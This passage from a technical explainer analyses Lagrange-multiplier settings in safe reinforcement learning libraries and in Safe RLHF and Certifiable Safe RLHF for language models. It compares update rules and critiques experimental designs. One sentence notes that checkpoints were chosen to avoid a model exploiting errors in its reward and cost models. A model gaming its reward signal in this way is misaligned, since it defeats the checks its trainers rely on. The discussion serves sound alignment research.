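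A new method tested against one of these baselines may therefore look safer early in training, or earn more reward, because of the baseline's starting value. *OmniSafe* (2023), which introduced the library, reports that its developers tested their algorithms in Safety Gym and speed-limit tasks for consistency with the original papers' results. Matching final scores would not rule out an effect of the starting value, because two programs can agree on final return and cost after 500 epochs and still differ greatly in the first 50.

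Epoch length also affects the number of multiplier updates in a run. OmniSafe's tutorial shows a run of 10 million steps with 20,000 steps per epoch, which gives 500 updates. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, which gave 333. SafePO trains the four-legged Doggo for 100 million steps and Point for 10 million, so at the same batch size a Doggo run has ten times as many updates. A multiplier that adapts too slowly for a Point run may therefore have enough time in a Doggo run.

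### What a baseline description should include

A multiplier's behavior depends on more than its starting value and learning rate. With SafePO's values, a softplus or log-space multiplier could take around 200 updates to reach 1 instead of 29. A paper should therefore name the parameterization and the optimizer, and specify whether the starting value is for the multiplier or for the stored number it is computed from. It should also give any cap and any controller strengths.

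Published formulas are not a reliable source for these details. OmniSafe's tutorial gives the multiplier's objective as (1 − λ)(J_r − λJ_c), which omits the cost limit and does not lead to the update rule printed just below it. The tutorial also puts the multiplier update after policy training, but its list of function calls puts it before. This one-epoch difference matters little if the multiplier changes slowly, but more if it can jump from 0 to 5.

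A larger discrepancy is that the formula in OmniSafe's documentation adds the controller's output to the old multiplier, whereas Stooke and colleagues use the output as the new multiplier. Adding it would make the proportional term accumulate like an integral term. With FSRL's strengths, a learning rate of 1 and an excess of 25, the multiplier would take four updates to pass 5, instead of 300. The documented formula probably doesn't describe the code, because it contains a learning rate that the controller class doesn't have as a setting. If a paper names the exact version of its code, readers can check which rule it used.

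To interpret multiplier settings, a reader needs to know not only the update rule but also the cost limit, the number of environment steps between multiplier updates, the number of episodes behind each cost average, and any scaling of reward or cost. SafePO can normalize observations, rewards and costs separately. Its developers found that normalizing observations consistently helped, while normalizing rewards sometimes did not, particularly in the speed-limit tasks for Hopper and Walker2d. Reward normalization also changes the multiplier value that balances reward against cost.

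According to OmniSafe's tutorial, a large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier can lower the reward, and a small one can lead to violations. Even a complete list of settings does not show which of these happened to a baseline. A paper can show this by plotting the baseline's cost and multiplier from the first epoch and reporting cumulative violation next to the final scores.

### Safe RLHF

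Lagrange multipliers are now used to train language models as well as robots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, and PPO then trains the language model to write responses that score well. A single score has to balance helpfulness against harm. These conflict when, for example, a user asks how to commit a crime and the most informative answer is also the most dangerous.

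*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues, separated judgements of helpfulness from judgements of harmlessness. Annotators ranked responses once for each quality and also labelled each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels pushed the cost model's scores above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones. This matters for the multiplier because rankings alone provide no natural place to set the cost limit.

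In this setting an episode is one response, and the constraint applies to the average cost score over many prompts. A very safe answer to one prompt can therefore offset a harmful answer to another. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe, but they constrained the average instead because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee safety for all possible responses.

They update the multiplier in log-space, using a moving average of the cost scores, and divide the policy's objective by 1 + λ. The division interacts with a penalty that keeps the language model close to its original version. Let r and c be the reward and cost scores, k the closeness term, which is lower on average the further the model drifts, and β its weight. Dai and colleagues add βk to the reward and subtract it from the cost. Apart from the effects of PPO's clipping, the combined signal is:

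(r + βk − λ(c − βk)) / (1 + λ) = (r − λc) / (1 + λ) + βk

The closeness term thus keeps its full weight β however large λ becomes. If βk were added only to the reward, it would be divided by 1 + λ, and the model could drift further when λ was high. Another term, which trains the model to reproduce example responses, is not divided, so its relative weight grows with λ, like that of the entropy bonus in robot training.

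### The paper's settings and the public script

Dai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new data for each. PKU-Alignment, the team behind the code, also published a training script with different settings. The last row of the table assumes that the average score stays 2 above the threshold and that the script uses the paper's update.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Public script |
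|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Step size | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| Cap | None listed | None listed | None listed | 5 |
| Cost threshold | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Weight of the closeness term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weight of the example responses | 8 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Updates from start to λ = 5 | 41 | 24 | 11 | 5 |

The script's multiplier rises about eight times as fast as the one in round 1. The regularization weights also differ, so the script is a fair example of the method but doesn't reproduce any round in the paper. The excess of 25 used for the robot libraries would be unrealistically large here, because the plotted cost scores mostly lie within about 10 of zero.

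The multiplier can rise quickly from these starting values, but it falls slowly. With a step size of 0.01 and an average score 3 below the threshold, it takes about 300 updates to fall from 1 to 0.1, roughly the length of the training curve that Dai and colleagues plot for round 1. Because of this slow fall, training still applies some penalty for harmfulness after the model has met the constraint.

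Early violations also matter less in language-model training than for a robot in the real world, because harmful responses written during training need not reach any user. Dai and colleagues could discard the end of a run. They compared versions of the model from different points in training, using a small human evaluation and automatic scores, and kept one that had trained enough without exploiting errors in the reward and cost models. This selection can hide problems with the multiplier, because only one version needs to be good.

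Over the three rounds, the share of responses that human annotators judged harmful fell from 53 percent to 2.5 percent on the evaluation prompts, and the model also became more helpful. But each round added new data, and the later rounds included prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The improvement therefore cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone.

### Learned and fixed weights in Safe RLHF

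To test the learned multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained comparison models on the reward score minus a fixed weight times the cost score. They tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 and measured how often each model's responses beat those of Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the learned multiplier.

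This result supports adapting the multiplier, although the comparison is coarser than the one by Spoor and colleagues, who tested 25 fixed values per task. Dai and colleagues tested no fixed weights between 2 and 5, and the best one could lie in that range. They also did not select the weight at which the average cost meets the threshold, so the fixed and learned models may have ended at different levels of safety.

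Regularization may also have differed, because the fixed-weight formula doesn't divide by one plus the weight. If those runs kept the same penalty for moving away from the original model, a weight of 10 would make the training signal opposing that penalty up to 11 times as large as it would be with the division, and the model could drift further from its original behaviour. Some of the damage at high weights might come from this drift. A fairer test would divide the fixed-weight objective by one plus the weight too.

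Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) also report severe multiplier oscillation at badly chosen learning rates in *RedRFT*, a benchmark for fine-tuning language models.

### A fixed rectified penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, propose dropping the learned multiplier. They argue that it needs tuning, makes training unstable and comes with guarantees that hold only on average over training. Turning such a guarantee into one for a single model would require averaging policies, which they consider impossible for large language models. They train on this objective instead, with a fixed λ of 20:

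J_r − λ max(0, J_c − d)

The max makes the penalty "rectified", meaning it applies only to cost above the limit. The model trains on reward alone while the average cost of a batch is under the limit, and on reward minus 20 times the cost when the average is above it. The multiplier effectively jumps between 0 and 20, which is the kind of change Yu and colleagues designed their method to smooth.

With a rectified penalty, λ only has to exceed the balancing value λ*, not equal it. By the theorem of Paternain and colleagues, a policy whose cost exceeds the limit by e can gain at most λ*e more return than the best policy within the limit. A rectified penalty with λ above λ* subtracts more than that, so a policy that breaks the limit always has a lower penalized return than the best policy within it. An ordinary fixed penalty with λ above λ* would push the cost below the limit and waste return,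 but the rectified penalty does not reward reducing the cost below the limit.

The designer still needs an upper bound on λ*. Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under their objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the reward. If R_max is 10, for example, a λ of 200 keeps the violation to at most 0.05. The proof assumes that the best safe policy has a non-negative return. If returns can be as low as −R_max, the required λ doubles.

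Pandit and colleagues use λ = 20, which is too small for this theorem to guarantee much. With R_max = 10, the theorem limits the violation to at most 0.5, but their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so a limit of 0.5 plus a violation of 0.5 allows even the maximum cost. They acknowledge that they use a moderate λ and no information about R_max. A smaller λ can still work, since it only has to exceed λ*, but the evidence must then come from experiments. Their constraint also applies to the average cost, as in Safe RLHF, so even a sufficient λ would not make every response safe.

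Pandit and colleagues list the threshold d as −0.4 and −0.5. Scores between 0 and 1 always exceed a negative threshold, so the penalty would never switch off and the method would reduce to a fixed penalty of 20. The minus sign probably reflects a different convention, because elsewhere they treat scores below 0.5 as safe.

### What the fixed penalty achieved

Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model as well as the objective. They trained theirs only on safe and unsafe labels because, in their analysis, the rankings in Safe RLHF can push the cost of safe responses above zero. On 1,000 test responses, they found that Safe RLHF's cost model marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe, while their own marked 22. This is hard to reconcile with the roughly 86 percent classification accuracy that Dai and colleagues report for their combined cost model. If Pandit and colleagues are right, no multiplier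 setting would work with such a biased cost model, because λ would keep rising in response to harmless answers.

They trained a model with each combination of cost model and objective to separate the effects of the two changes. Human evaluators judged the models' responses to prompts from the team's own collection and to the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public set of requests designed to elicit harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of responses judged safe, followed by the percentage judged both safe and helpful.

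| Cost model | Objective | Own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 64.0 / 59.2 | 57.0 / 47.0 |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 70.3 / 63.0 | 67.5 / 62.5 |
| New | Learned multiplier | 75.3 / 65.6 | 71.0 / 64.5 |
| New | Fixed rectified penalty | 93.6 / 90.3 | 91.5 / 85.5 |

The fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6 to 10 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18 to 20 with the new one, without reducing helpfulness. WildGuard, an automatic safety classifier, ranked the four models in the same order on JailbreakBench. In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the full new method to Safe RLHF 54 percent of the time for helpfulness and 59 percent for harmlessness, counting each tie as half a win.

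These gains are sizeable, but they do not show that a multiplier should stay fixed, because the new objective also used a weight of 20, which the learned multiplier could not have reached under the public script's cap of 5. Testing a learned multiplier with a higher cap, or an unrectified fixed penalty of 20, would show how much of the gain comes from a larger penalty.

The smaller range of the new cost model's scores could also explain why the learned multiplier fell furthest behind with that model. Safe RLHF's cost scores can exceed the threshold by several points, whereas the new model's scores lie between 0 and 1 and can exceed a limit of 0.5 by at most 0.5. At the public script's step size of 0.1, a log-space multiplier needs 4 updates to go from 1 to 5 with an excess of 3, but 28 with an excess of 0.3. If the runs with the new cost model kept Safe RLHF's multiplier settings, λ would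 have changed much more slowly, and the penalty would have been weaker at any given λ.

Another experiment by Pandit and colleagues shows that the fixed weight also needs tuning. With a λ between 3 and 10, which they describe as dynamic, many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. A fixed λ of 30 put every response in the safe region but made many much less helpful. They chose 20 after trying several values, and they acknowledge that the right value depends on the task. The right value also depends on the units of reward, as the balancing value does.
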